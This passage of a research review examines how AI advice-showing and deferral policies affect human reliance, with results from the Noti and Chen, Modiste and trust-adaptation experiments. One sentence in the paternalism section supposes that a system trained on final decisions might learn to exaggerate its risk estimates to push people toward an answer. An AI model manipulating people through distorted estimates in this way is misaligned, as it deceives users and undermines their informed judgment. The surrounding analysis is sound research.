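How well a replay result predicts performance in real use depends on what the system does with the estimate. Routing is the easiest case, because a clinician's recorded unaided diagnosis is a reasonable guide to what the same clinician would have decided if the system had passed them the case. But clinicians who know they receive only the difficult cases may read them differently, which is why Dvijotham and colleagues name prospective studies as the next step.

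For a system that shows or withholds advice, the records need to include decisions made with and without advice. Even then, people may respond differently once advice becomes selective, as they did in Noti and Chen's experiment. For a displayed estimate, there are no relevant records because nobody in the data saw the indicator.

A real signal may also add nothing to what people already know. The AI in the endoscopy experiment didn't display its confidence, but its diagnosis could flicker or disappear from one video frame to the next, and the endoscopists took this as a sign of hesitation. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its diagnosis 89% of the time if they thought its confidence was very high and 28% of the time if they thought it was very low. An indicator based on the same flickering could score well in a replay test and still leave their decisions unchanged.

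Summary figures can hide errors that matter to patients. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026), a deferral rule sent a larger share of malignant than benign cases to human review. But one version, based only on the model's confidence, left 46 cancers that the model had classified as benign without human review. The paper argues that replay tests should report such errors alongside the share of cases deferred. It also says that judging the whole workflow requires outcomes from prospective or reader studies.

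*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a live study, gives some idea of how people treat flagged cases. An AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional human reading. The readers recalled only 55 of the women for further tests, and 11 had cancer. Readers often dismissed a flag after comparing the new mammogram with earlier ones. A replay test that assumed readers would recall every flagged woman would have predicted 1,345 recalls.

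## Live experiments with policies trained in advance

Unlike a replay test, a live experiment can show how people decide when an indicator changes what they see. Noti and Chen ran the fullest live test of a policy that shows or withholds advice. Each of their 1,096 online participants estimated how likely 50 criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their release.

Noti and Chen randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group never saw the algorithm's risk estimate. The other four gave an initial estimate for each defendant and could then revise it if the algorithm's estimate appeared. One of these groups always saw the algorithm's estimate, and another saw it at random, about a quarter of the time. For the fourth group, a learned policy showed it when the algorithm seemed likely to be more accurate than the participant. For the fifth, a "perfect" policy used the true outcomes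 to show it exactly when the algorithm was more accurate.

The learned policy was the random forest described earlier, trained on 6,250 predictions that 250 other people had made without advice. Noti and Chen expanded these to 81,058 examples by adding copies of the defendants with slightly different ages and simulating more predictions similar to the real ones. They did not train the policy further during the experiment.

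### Accuracy with and without the policy

| Group | Correct choices to show or withhold | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52.5% | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| Random advice | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Constant advice | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| **Learned policy** | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Perfect policy | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 |
| Algorithm alone | – | about 0.80 | about 0.60 |

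The learned policy made the right choice about whether to show advice in 74.1% of cases, compared with 42.0% for always advising. That comparison overstates the policy's benefit, because never advising would have been right in 62.5% of the cases in the learned-policy group. The policy showed advice in 37% of cases, and the algorithm was more accurate than the participant in about two-thirds of those. The policy also withheld about a third of the advice that would have been more accurate than the participant.

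Participants with the learned policy made better predictions than those with constant advice on both the quadratic and linear scores, and the differences were statistically significant. The learned policy closed about a fifth of the gap between constant advice and the perfect policy on the quadratic score and almost three-fifths on the linear score.

The two scores also disagree about whether participants with the learned policy beat the algorithm. If v is the estimate and y is 1 for a defendant who violated the terms and 0 for one who complied, then:

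- linear score = 1 − |y − v|
- quadratic score = 1 − (y − v)²

The linear score works like the reward in the earlier replay test, so it favours extreme estimates, but the quadratic score does not. If a defendant has a 30% chance of violating the terms, an honest estimate of 30% gets an average quadratic score of 0.79, and an estimate of 0% gets 0.70. The algorithm's developers had trained it to minimise squared error, and it never estimated 0%. Participants with the learned policy did so in 11% of their initial estimates, which helps explain why they beat the algorithm on the linear score and lost to it on the quadratic one.

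The quadratic score is the better measure, since estimating 0% for every defendant would beat even the perfect policy on the linear score. Noti and Chen also based participants' bonuses on the quadratic score and told them that honest estimates would earn them more. But even the quadratic score is easy to do well on. About 33% of the defendants violated their terms, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, the same as participants with the learned policy.

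It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from withholding advice. When the learned policy showed participants the algorithm's estimate, they also saw a message saying that their own prediction was "likely to have high error" and advising them to change it. The perfect policy used the same message, but participants given random or constant advice saw only the algorithm's estimate. The learned policy therefore used an indicator both to withhold advice and to tell participants that their prediction was probably poor. An experiment could separate these two uses by showing everyone the algorithm's estimate every time and adding the message only when the policy called for it.

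### The scarcity effect

Participants responded much more strongly to advice when they didn't always receive it. When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, those with the learned policy adopted its exact estimate 73.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% for random advice and 30.5% for constant advice. Noti and Chen also measured how far participants moved towards the algorithm's estimate. Someone who changes an estimate from 60% to 40% after seeing advice of 20% has moved halfway. On average, participants moved 81% of the way with the learned policy, 77% with random advice and 32% with constant advice.

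Noti and Chen call this stronger response to rarer advice the scarcity effect. Their best evidence comes from the participants with random advice, because chance largely determined how much advice each of them received. Those who received less advice responded more strongly, with a correlation of −0.23 for exact adoption and −0.29 for the distance moved. Noti and Chen suggest that people may get used to frequent advice and see rare advice as more valuable.

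These correlations account for only 5% to 8% of the variation between participants. As Noti and Chen point out, extending the trend to people who receive advice every time would explain the weak response to constant advice. But most participants with random advice would by chance have received between about 13% and 37% of the possible advice, so this explanation assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data. The trend may also have another explanation, because the system showed no advice when a participant had already given the same estimate as the algorithm. People who tended to think like the algorithm therefore saw less of its advice, and they may have found it more convincing.

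Later work shows that advice can have a strong influence even when it is always available. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Neither option was wrong, so this wasn't over-reliance in the sense used here.

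Responding more strongly to advice helps only if the advice is good. Participants with random advice adopted it more than twice as often as those with constant advice, yet had a lower quadratic score. The learned policy did better because it was more selective, although about a third of the advice it showed was no more accurate than the participant's own estimate. The published adoption rates combine helpful and unhelpful advice, so they can't be used to separate the policy's effects on over-reliance and under-reliance.

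There is also a theoretical reason not to aim for the strongest possible response. Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, models a worker who doesn't realise that the AI's evidence overlaps with their own and so counts the shared evidence twice. Giving the AI too little weight can partly compensate for this. In data from the ChatBench benchmark, people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Even so, correcting their trust would have raised accuracy by only about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o, and by almost nothing with a small Llama model.

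### What happened to participants' own judgment

The learned policy seems to have improved participants' initial estimates as well as their final ones. With the learned policy, initial estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62.5% of cases, compared with 58.0% when participants always received advice and 52.5% when they received none. This share rose over the session only with the learned and perfect policies. As it rose, both policies showed less advice, which Noti and Chen compare to training wheels.

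Comparing participants' estimates with the algorithm's overstates how much they learned. Participants never found out what the defendants had done, so the algorithm's estimates were their only feedback. Measured against the true outcomes, initial estimates were somewhat better with the learned policy than without advice, but only participants with the perfect policy improved consistently during the session.

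The policy also helped people keep a skill that the algorithm lacked. Participants who received constant advice almost stopped giving estimates of 0%, which made up 2.2% of their initial estimates. With the learned policy, the share was 11.0%, about the same as without advice, and these estimates remained more accurate than average.

Other forms of AI help can have the opposite effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu and colleagues think immediate answers deprive people of the experience of working through a problem. Noti and Chen's participants had to commit to an answer before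 they saw any advice, which may have protected them from this effect. A policy attached to an assistant that answers before the person does might not have the same benefit.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed violations

Noti and Chen also classified estimates above 30% as high risk and the rest as low risk. A false positive is a defendant labelled high risk who complied, and a false negative is one labelled low risk who violated the terms.

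| | Constant advice | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| **False-positive rate** | 38.0% | 22.9% |
| **False-negative rate** | 41.8% | 51.4% |
| **False positives per 1,000 defendants** | 256 | 154 |
| **False negatives per 1,000 defendants** | 136 | 168 |

The policy therefore produced about 100 fewer false positives per 1,000 defendants, but about 30 more false negatives. A court that considered a missed violation more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer constant advice. These errors in judging defendants don't correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance, because someone can produce a false positive either by following the algorithm or by ignoring it.

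Under both policies, Black defendants who complied were more likely than white ones to be falsely flagged. The false-positive rate was 31.9% for Black defendants and 13.2% for white defendants with the learned policy, compared with 45.6% and 29.7% with constant advice. The learned policy lowered the rate for both groups, but the gap between them grew from about 16 to 19 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The gap in false-negative rates shrank significantly. On a measure that combines the two gaps, the algorithm alone was more biased against Black defendants than people were under any of the policies, even though it had no information about race.

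All the participants were online workers who assessed short descriptions. Noti and Chen say their results may not apply to judges, who have more expertise and make decisions with real consequences.

### Predicting whether people will accept advice

Noti and Chen's policy accounts for whether the algorithm is likely to be more accurate, but not whether the person will listen. In *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) developed TeamRules, which accounts for both. It learns simple if-then rules for making recommendations and shows a recommendation only if a separate model predicts at least a 50% chance that the person will accept it.

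TeamRules also accounts for the time and effort people spend considering advice that contradicts them. Its designers set a cost α for each contradiction, measured relative to the cost of a wrong decision. Its training objective implies that a contradiction is worthwhile only if

P(person accepts) × [P(person wrong) − P(AI wrong)] > α

Suppose that α is 0.3, and that in some type of disagreement the person is wrong 70% of the time and the AI 30%. If the person has an 80% chance of accepting the advice, the left side is 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.32, so the advice is worth showing. With a 60% chance of acceptance, the left side is 0.24, so the advice is not worth showing.

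Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules only on simulated people, so their results provide no evidence about how real users behave. The table gives error rates on a dataset of loan decisions, with α set to zero. The system that always advises uses rules chosen only for their accuracy.

| Simulated person | Alone | Always advised | TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts advice only where their own judgment is weak** | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
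| **Mostly accepts it where their judgment is weak** | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| **Accepts it only where their judgment is strong** | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

TeamRules prevents a lot of over-reliance in the third row, where constant advice nearly doubles the error rate. But it does this by giving no advice at all, so it doesn't reduce under-reliance. These people still make the mistakes that the AI could have corrected, because they reject advice where they need it. In the first row, people already know when to accept advice, and giving it selectively slightly increases errors.

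The simulation assumed that the system knew exactly which advice each person would accept, although a separate test examined less accurate predictions. It also assumed that people's willingness to accept advice doesn't depend on how often they receive it, which is a serious problem if the scarcity effect is real. Participants who always received advice in Noti and Chen's experiment adopted only 30.5% of it. A system trained on their responses might predict that they would ignore most advice and therefore withhold it, even though the same people might have followed it if they had seen advice less often.

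### Choosing the form of support

A policy can also choose *how* to help. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested policies that choose among four options: no support, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that reveals both. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for example, a set with pilates might be better than one with running.

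To collect training data, the researchers gave 142 people randomly varied support on 24 questions each. They described each decision by five features: the type of question, whether the AI was right, the person's initial knowledge, their record on that type of question, and their "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. These features define 64 contexts, which makes 256 combinations of context and form of support, since there were four forms. The 3,408 decisions provide an average of about 13 from which to learn about each combination.

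The researchers used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, to train one policy to maximise accuracy and another to maximise learning. They set the accuracy policy to ignore future rewards, so it picks the form of support with the best results so far in each context. The learning policy is also based on how well people later answered similar questions without help.

In the first experiment, with 316 people, the AI was right on 15 of 21 questions. The accuracy policy led to significantly more correct answers than showing a recommendation and explanation every time. Participants with a high need for cognition answered 75% of the questions correctly, more than the 59% they got right unaided and the AI's 71.4%.

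The second experiment had 964 people and compared six policies. The AI was right on 11 of 15 questions. The accuracy policy again beat constant recommendations, and it also beat constant explanations and support chosen at random. This time, participants with a low need for cognition outperformed the AI, with 77% against 73.3%. The advantage over constant recommendations appeared in both groups in both experiments, but complementarity appeared in a different group each time.

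A major limitation of these results is that the policy had information about whether the AI was right. It mostly withheld the AI's recommendation when the AI was wrong and helped people follow it when the AI was right. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep other factors from affecting the results. The experiments are therefore closer to a test of Noti and Chen's perfect policy than of their learned one.

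Even with this information, the policy fell well short of the possible gain. If the participants who scored 75% had followed the AI whenever it was right and kept their unaided accuracy of 59% on the other questions, they would have scored about 88%. Some of the shortfall was probably under-reliance, but the paper doesn't measure that separately.

The paper measures over-reliance as the share of wrong answers among questions where the AI was wrong and the participant received some form of support. In the second experiment, participants with a low need for cognition over-relied more with explanations alone than with recommendations and explanations together, even though explanations alone left them to work out the answer themselves. An explanation that praises running for its intensity still points towards the set with running, so people can think carefully about it and be misled. These participants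 also learned more with explanations alone, so low over-reliance is not a good sign of learning, or the reverse.

Learning was harder to improve than accuracy. In the first experiment, the learning policy led to better results than the accuracy policy on later unaided questions only among people with a low need for cognition. In the larger second experiment, it had no significant advantage for people with either low or high need for cognition.

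The work has since appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, according to Harvard's engineering school. In the school's summary, the system is described as taking the AI's confidence into account. In the 2024 version, which reports experiments of the same two sizes, the policy used the AI's actual correctness instead. The policy still needs to be tested with a real confidence score, which is sometimes high when the AI is wrong.

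### Estimating who is more likely to be right

Ma and colleagues' experiment is more realistic in this respect because their system had to estimate both the AI's and the person's chance of being right. Participants first made 20 income predictions unaided and corrected the system's rules. They then made 20 more predictions, and the AI was right on 14 of them. The system kept its model of each participant fixed during this second part, unlike policies that learn during use.

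Ma and colleagues recruited 300 people, analysed the results of 289, and compared five conditions.

| Condition | What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Only the case | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | The AI's answer and both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | The AI's answer at once if the AI was more likely to be right, otherwise only after an initial answer | **76.7%** |
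| Adaptive recommendation | An explanation every time, but the AI's answer only if the AI was more likely to be right | 75.4% |

All three uses of the estimates gave better results than either party alone, whereas showing the AI's confidence didn't help. But the gains were small. Even the adaptive workflow led to only about one more correct answer in 20 than showing the AI's confidence did. It was also the only one of the three with a statistically significant advantage over showing confidence at the 5% level (p = 0.027, against 0.078 for the other two).

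The benefit came from less over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants agreed with it significantly less often under the adaptive workflow and adaptive recommendation than when shown AI confidence. The reduction with direct display was less certain (p = 0.07). When the AI was right, agreement didn't differ significantly from the AI-confidence condition, so there is no evidence that the estimates reduced under-reliance. There was little under-reliance to reduce, since people without any AI gave the same answer in about 80% of those cases. Because people often reach the AI's answer on their own, agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

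In some cases the system rated the participant as more likely to be right, but the AI had the correct answer. Participants who couldn't see that answer were significantly less accurate in these cases than those in the direct-display and adaptive-workflow conditions, who could. They also seemed to follow the AI less when they did see its answer. Ma and colleagues think they got into the habit of deciding for themselves because the answer was often missing.

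This is the opposite of the scarcity effect, but the two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. When Noti and Chen's learned policy showed advice, it signaled to participants that they had probably made a mistake, whereas Ma and colleagues' system only showed the AI's answer. Ma and colleagues' participants also saw an explanation every time, so they always received some input from the AI. Until an experiment varies these features separately, designers shouldn't assume that showing advice less often will make people take it more seriously.

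Displaying the estimates directly hides nothing, but people can disregard them. About a quarter of participants in that condition said they ignored the estimates, and almost as many doubted that a system could judge their ability. About a third said they followed whichever party had the higher estimate.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold advice?

It seems paternalistic for a system to withhold relevant information because it expects a competent adult to misuse it, and the cases in which the hidden answer was correct strengthen this ethical objection. People can't weigh advice they never see, and they can't dispute the system's rating of their ability if nobody tells them about it.

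One reply is that the person still makes the decision and receives honest advice whenever the system shows it. Noti and Chen deliberately kept their risk algorithm separate from the advising policy. A single system trained to improve people's final decisions might learn to exaggerate its risk estimates to push people toward the right decision. Separating the two prevents this, but a policy can still steer people by choosing when to advise them.

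A stronger reply is that showing advice also affects how people answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined to answer. They were right only about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. This supports withholding advice that is known to be wrong, but a real policy has to rely on an estimate of whether the advice is wrong, so it will sometimes hide advice that is right.

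Ma and colleagues also found no significant difference in how much autonomy participants felt they had, even when the system hid the AI's answer. This is weak evidence, since each condition had fewer than 60 people and nothing important depended on their decisions. People can also feel autonomous without having the relevant information.

A compromise is to show the advice only when people press a button. In the training data for the exercise experiments, people with a high need for cognition pressed it 52% of the time and those with a low need 21%, so the button reduces exposure while still letting people see the advice if they want it. People who press it can still be misled, because the wrong advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments had much the same effect whether people requested it or simply saw it.

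Designers disagree about how much the system should reveal to users and let them control. Ma and colleagues suggest conveying the estimates implicitly, through the order or presence of advice, because exact percentages can look more reliable than they are. This approach makes the paternalism worse, since users can't question an estimate they don't know about. The exercise study argues instead that users, not their managers, should set the system's goals and decide which personal characteristics it may track. An employer could otherwise use a measure such as need for cognition to discriminate against them.

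There is little reason to call the policy paternalistic if users have agreed to it, know when it is withholding something and can open it anyway. But the user's consent isn't enough when someone else bears the consequences. A doctor may be happy to work without an AI's warning when the doctor's judgment is rated more reliable than the AI's, but the patient would be harmed if the hidden warning was correct.

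## Live experiments that adapt to the individual user

Bhatt and colleagues built Modiste, a tool that revises its policy after each decision, whereas the policies in the previous section stayed fixed. Modiste could therefore learn, for example, that one person needs help with biology and another with mathematics.

### How Modiste learns

Modiste is a contextual bandit whose options are forms of support, such as a model's answer or no help. People find out the right answer after each decision. Apart from some exploration, Modiste picks the support with the lowest estimated error rate for that person on similar cases.

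Bhatt and colleagues tried two ways to estimate the error rate. Both place each image or question on a two-dimensional map, with similar cases close together. The first is LinUCB, the bandit described earlier, which assumes that the error rate changes linearly across the map. That assumption fails if, for instance, someone needs help with topics on opposite sides of the map but not with those in between.

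The second method, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), makes no such assumption. It finds the eight earlier cases closest to the new one and calculates the person's error rate with each form of support. Suppose the new case is a biology question. The person saw a language model's answer in five of the eight neighbouring cases and got one wrong (20%). They worked alone in the other three and got two wrong (67%), so KNN would show the model's answer. To explore, it chooses support at random for the first 25 cases and 10% of the time after that.

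### Results with 80 people

Thirty online participants each identified the animals in 100 photographs. The researchers had distorted every photograph except those of birds, so people needed help with the rest. A simulated model was always right about deer and cats and always wrong about the other animals. The other source of help was the labels that about 50 other people had given the original image, which were informative only for horses and frogs.

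Another 50 participants answered 60 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer science, US foreign policy and elementary mathematics. They worked either alone or with answers from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model. The model was right on 87% to 91% of the questions in the first three subjects but only 29% in mathematics, where the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy.

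In each task, some groups used Modiste and others always received the same support. Another group used a population-wide policy, which gave everyone the support selected by a majority of ten policies learned from earlier participants. The researchers compared error rates over the last ten cases.

On the photographs, both versions of Modiste led to fewer errors than any other policy, and KNN's advantage over each was statistically significant. On the questions, both versions beat working alone but did no better on average than always showing the language model's answer. Most people were better off with the model. Each group had only five people for the photographs and ten for the questions, so each average is based on only 50 or 100 decisions.

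The success with photographs is limited evidence for personalisation. The distortions made almost everyone need the same help: none for birds, the model for deer and cats, and other people's labels for horses and frogs. One good policy could therefore have worked for everyone. The population-wide policy may have done worse because the ten policies behind it came from short, noisy sessions. The experiment shows that a system can learn a useful policy within 100 cases, but not that different people needed different policies. People plausibly did need different policies in the question task, but there Modiste did no better on average than always showing the model's answer.

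### When personalisation helps

Simulations showed more clearly who benefits. Bhatt and colleagues measured 20 people's error rates with each form of support, then simulated users with the same error rates. The table shows how many percentage points each policy's error rate was above the best possible rate on the question task.

| Policy | Best support depends on the topic | Same support is best for every topic |
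|---|---|---|
| No support | 22 | 18 |
| Language model every time | 12 | 18 |
| Population-wide | 12 | 19 |
| Modiste with LinUCB | 7 | 12 |
| **Modiste with KNN** | **5** | **5** |

The figures in the last column are averages over people who always do better with the model and people who always do better without it. A fixed policy is ideal for one of these groups and bad for the other. KNN's advantage was statistically significant in the middle column but not in the last, where results varied too much between individuals. For a third type of user, who does about equally well with any support, every policy was within about one point of the best.

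Adding forms of support slows learning. With five forms of support for the simulated photograph task, KNN's error rate was 19% after 50 cases, 14% after 100 and 11% after 250. Most people would expect a tool to be useful before they had made 250 similar decisions with immediate feedback.

Modiste was also less effective for participants in the question task who tended to follow wrong answers or reject correct ones. The correlation between sensible reliance and error rate was −0.47 for KNN and −0.59 for LinUCB. Part of this correlation is automatic, because someone who agrees with a correct answer is correct by definition. The result is still a concern because these people most need an indicator's help.

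Some participants also adapted to the language model. One noticed that it struggled with mathematics, so they stopped agreeing with it on math questions and relied on it heavily for other subjects. If people change how they use advice while the system is learning about them, its early observations can become misleading.

### Trust changes during use

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, object that Modiste's algorithm assumes a person will respond to the same support in the same way throughout. If a user follows three wrong answers in a row and loses trust in the AI, Modiste's records still describe how they behaved when they trusted it. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore propose adapting to the user's current level of trust.

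In the experiments, each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Without help, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

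The AI was simulated. Its calibrated version was right on 71% of problems. Some laypeople worked with an overconfident version that was right on 64%.

A preliminary study with 60 laypeople and 20 doctors looked only at disagreement cases. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the three settings, the correlation between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are high partly because the researchers first averaged the decisions at each trust level, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. They don't show that a trust rating can predict a single decision that reliably.

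### Explanations, counter-explanations and pauses

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested whether the AI could offset the effects of very low or very high trust. When a participant's last rating was below 5, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. When the rating was above 8, it added a counter-explanation with one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. Other participants saw these texts every time or never. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

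To judge the results, the researchers added the under-reliance rate to the over-reliance rate and called the sum "total inappropriate reliance". In the earlier 100-case example, this sum would be 25% + 60% = 85%. Someone who switches at random scores 100% on average, however often they switch.

The table compares adaptive support with no added text, and the ranges cover the three settings. The table includes only cases of disagreement in which trust was low or high enough to trigger the text.

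| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted error** | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
| **Total inappropriate reliance** | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| **Accuracy of final decisions** | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The headline figures, a 38% fall in inappropriate reliance and a 20% gain in accuracy, are the best results in this table. The improvements were smaller across all disagreements, and the table leaves out cases where people and the AI agreed. The paper's text doesn't make clear whether the changes are relative or in percentage points.

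Showing the same texts every time was less helpful. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Among laypeople with the calibrated AI, it increased under-reliance when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these participants saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing them. In a further experiment, participants made better decisions with both kinds of text, each shown at its own trust level, than with either kind alone.

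The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the comparison of low-trust moments is not fully randomised because the support itself could change who later reported low trust. People who often distrusted the AI also contributed more of these moments. The statistical tests allowed for repeated decisions by the same person, but they can't correct for differences in who reaches low trust. The researchers found similar trends when they averaged each person's results first, but most groups had fewer than five people with enough data to calculate the total.

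Another experiment, with laypeople and the calibrated AI, added only a delay. When trust was high, participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making their final decision, which gave them time to examine the answer. This delay reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, they saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared, so they had nothing to examine while they waited. The message had no clear benefit.

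The method also worked with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The system generated ten chains of reasoning for each science question and used the most common answer. It showed a chain that led to this answer as a supporting explanation, and a chain that led to the other answer as a counter-explanation. Each group had 30 people. In disagreements at low or high trust, accuracy rose from 58.4% without adaptation to 67.8% with it, and total inappropriate reliance fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. The paper reports no significance test for this comparison.

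The counter-explanations in this version may have carried some extra information. The system could show one only if at least one of the ten chains had reached the other answer, so participants never saw one when all ten agreed. The system already displayed the share of chains that agreed as the model's confidence, but a written argument may be harder to overlook than a percentage.

### Trust does not show who is right

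A person's trust indicates whether they are more prone to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, but not whether the AI is right in the current case. Suppose that when someone disagrees with the AI, they accept its answer 80% of the time if their trust is high and 30% if it is low, whether or not the answer is right. The chance of each mistake then depends on both their trust and the AI's chance of being right.

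| Trust | Chance that the AI is right | Chance of over-reliance | Chance of under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 8% | 18% |
| High | 40% | 48% | 8% |
| Low | 90% | 3% | 63% |
| Low | 20% | 24% | 14% |

It makes sense to raise doubts with a trusting user when the AI has only a 40% chance of being right. If the chance is 90%, even a trusting user is more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one, so a counter-explanation could do harm. Similarly, an argument for the AI's answer could mislead a distrustful user when that answer is probably wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may not be a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest that future systems also consider the confidence of both the user and the AI.

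An indicator should therefore use trust as one more feature. Modiste could add the user's latest trust rating to its context and learn separate error rates for high and low trust. This would answer much of the objection, although a bandit would still not account for how its current choice affects later trust. Nobody has yet compared this version, the original Modiste and a simple trust threshold in the same experiment.

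### Estimating trust from past interactions

All the adaptive support in these experiments depended on participants reporting their trust after every problem. Reporting didn't seem to change their behaviour, since a group that never reported trust had similar accuracy and reliance rates. But a doctor is unlikely to rate their trust after every patient, so Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a system could infer a user's trust from the interaction itself.

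One of their methods keeps a running average of the AI's successes and failures:

τₜ = r × (2aₜ − 1) + (1 − r) × τₜ₋₁

Here τ is the estimated trust, which starts at 0, a is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly the estimate changes. With r = 0.3, two correct answers raise the estimate to 0.30 and then 0.51. A wrong answer then lowers it to 0.06.

The researchers tuned the methods on 45 participants' sessions and tested them on 30 others, with 900 interactions in total.

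| Basis of the estimate | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy in the last five cases | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's so far | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running average of AI successes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Running average weighted by AI confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression model of changes in trust | **0.51** | 0.39 | 0.50 |

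Even at the best correlation, 0.51, the estimate accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in reported trust. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of relevant moments that the method flags, and a perfect score is 1. Suppose that trust is low in 20 of 100 cases. A method with an F1 of 0.5 might flag 20 cases and be right about only ten. Ten people would get a supporting explanation they didn't need, and another ten would miss one they did need. Since always showing explanations sometimes made decisions worse, misdirected ones could cancel out much of the benefit.

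One likely reason for the poor results is that people start with different attitudes to AI. Two users who see the same sequence of successes and failures get the same running average, even if one began with a trust of 8 and the other with a trust of 3. Asking users to rate their trust once at the start might help, but Srinivasan and Thomason didn't test this.

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, let the starting point vary. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of several states that nobody can observe directly. Theirs has three states, which correspond to low, medium and high trust, and three parts:

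- an initial model, which estimates the person's starting state from their background and the first task
- a transition model, which estimates how the state changes after each result
- a decision model, which estimates how likely a person in each state is to accept the AI's answer

Suppose people accept 30% of answers in the low state, 60% in the medium state and 90% in the high state, and all three states are equally likely at first. If the person accepts an answer, their probabilities of being in each state become 17%, 33% and 50%. The transition model then adjusts these probabilities according to whether the AI was right. The full method finds the most likely sequence of states and uses it to predict the next decision.

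The researchers fitted the model to 245 people who each made 20 income predictions with an AI that was right on 15. It predicted the individual decisions of people left out of the training data better than logistic regression, a neural network and three other methods. In the fitted model, trust changed less when mistakes had worse consequences. People with high trust who had just accepted the AI's answer were about 15 percentage points more likely to keep that level of trust if the answer proved right than if it proved wrong.

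The researchers labelled the three states by how often people in each one accepted the AI's answers. They never asked participants how much they trusted the AI, so these results don't show that the model can detect trust. They also didn't record participants' initial answers, so a person who would have agreed with the AI anyway counts as having relied on it. The model may still help predict behaviour, but it was built, like the trust ratings, for settings where people learn the right answer immediately.

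### Eye movements and bodily signals

Eye-tracking might reveal how someone is reacting to the answer in front of them, which past results can't, and it doesn't interrupt the person. *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance* (Cao, Ke and colleagues, 2023) analysed 347 trials in which 35 people worked out what a block structure would look like from above or below. An AI's suggestion appeared once they had filled in four squares of the answer grid. The researchers tried to predict how closely the final grid would match the suggestion.

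Halfway through the task, the model's predictions for nine new users had a mean squared error of 0.031, or a typical error of about 18 percentage points in the share of matching squares. People who looked at the suggestion more often tended to end up closer to it. But the strongest predictor was how much their answer already agreed with the AI's, which has little to do with the AI's influence. Predictions made before the task began, using only background information and task difficulty, were already fairly accurate.

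Cao and colleagues also stress that they predicted reliance, not whether it was appropriate. A long look at an AI's answer could mean a person is about to accept it or is suspicious of it. A system can also use a model designed for the halfway point only if it knows when the person is halfway through, which would be hard to judge during a medical diagnosis.

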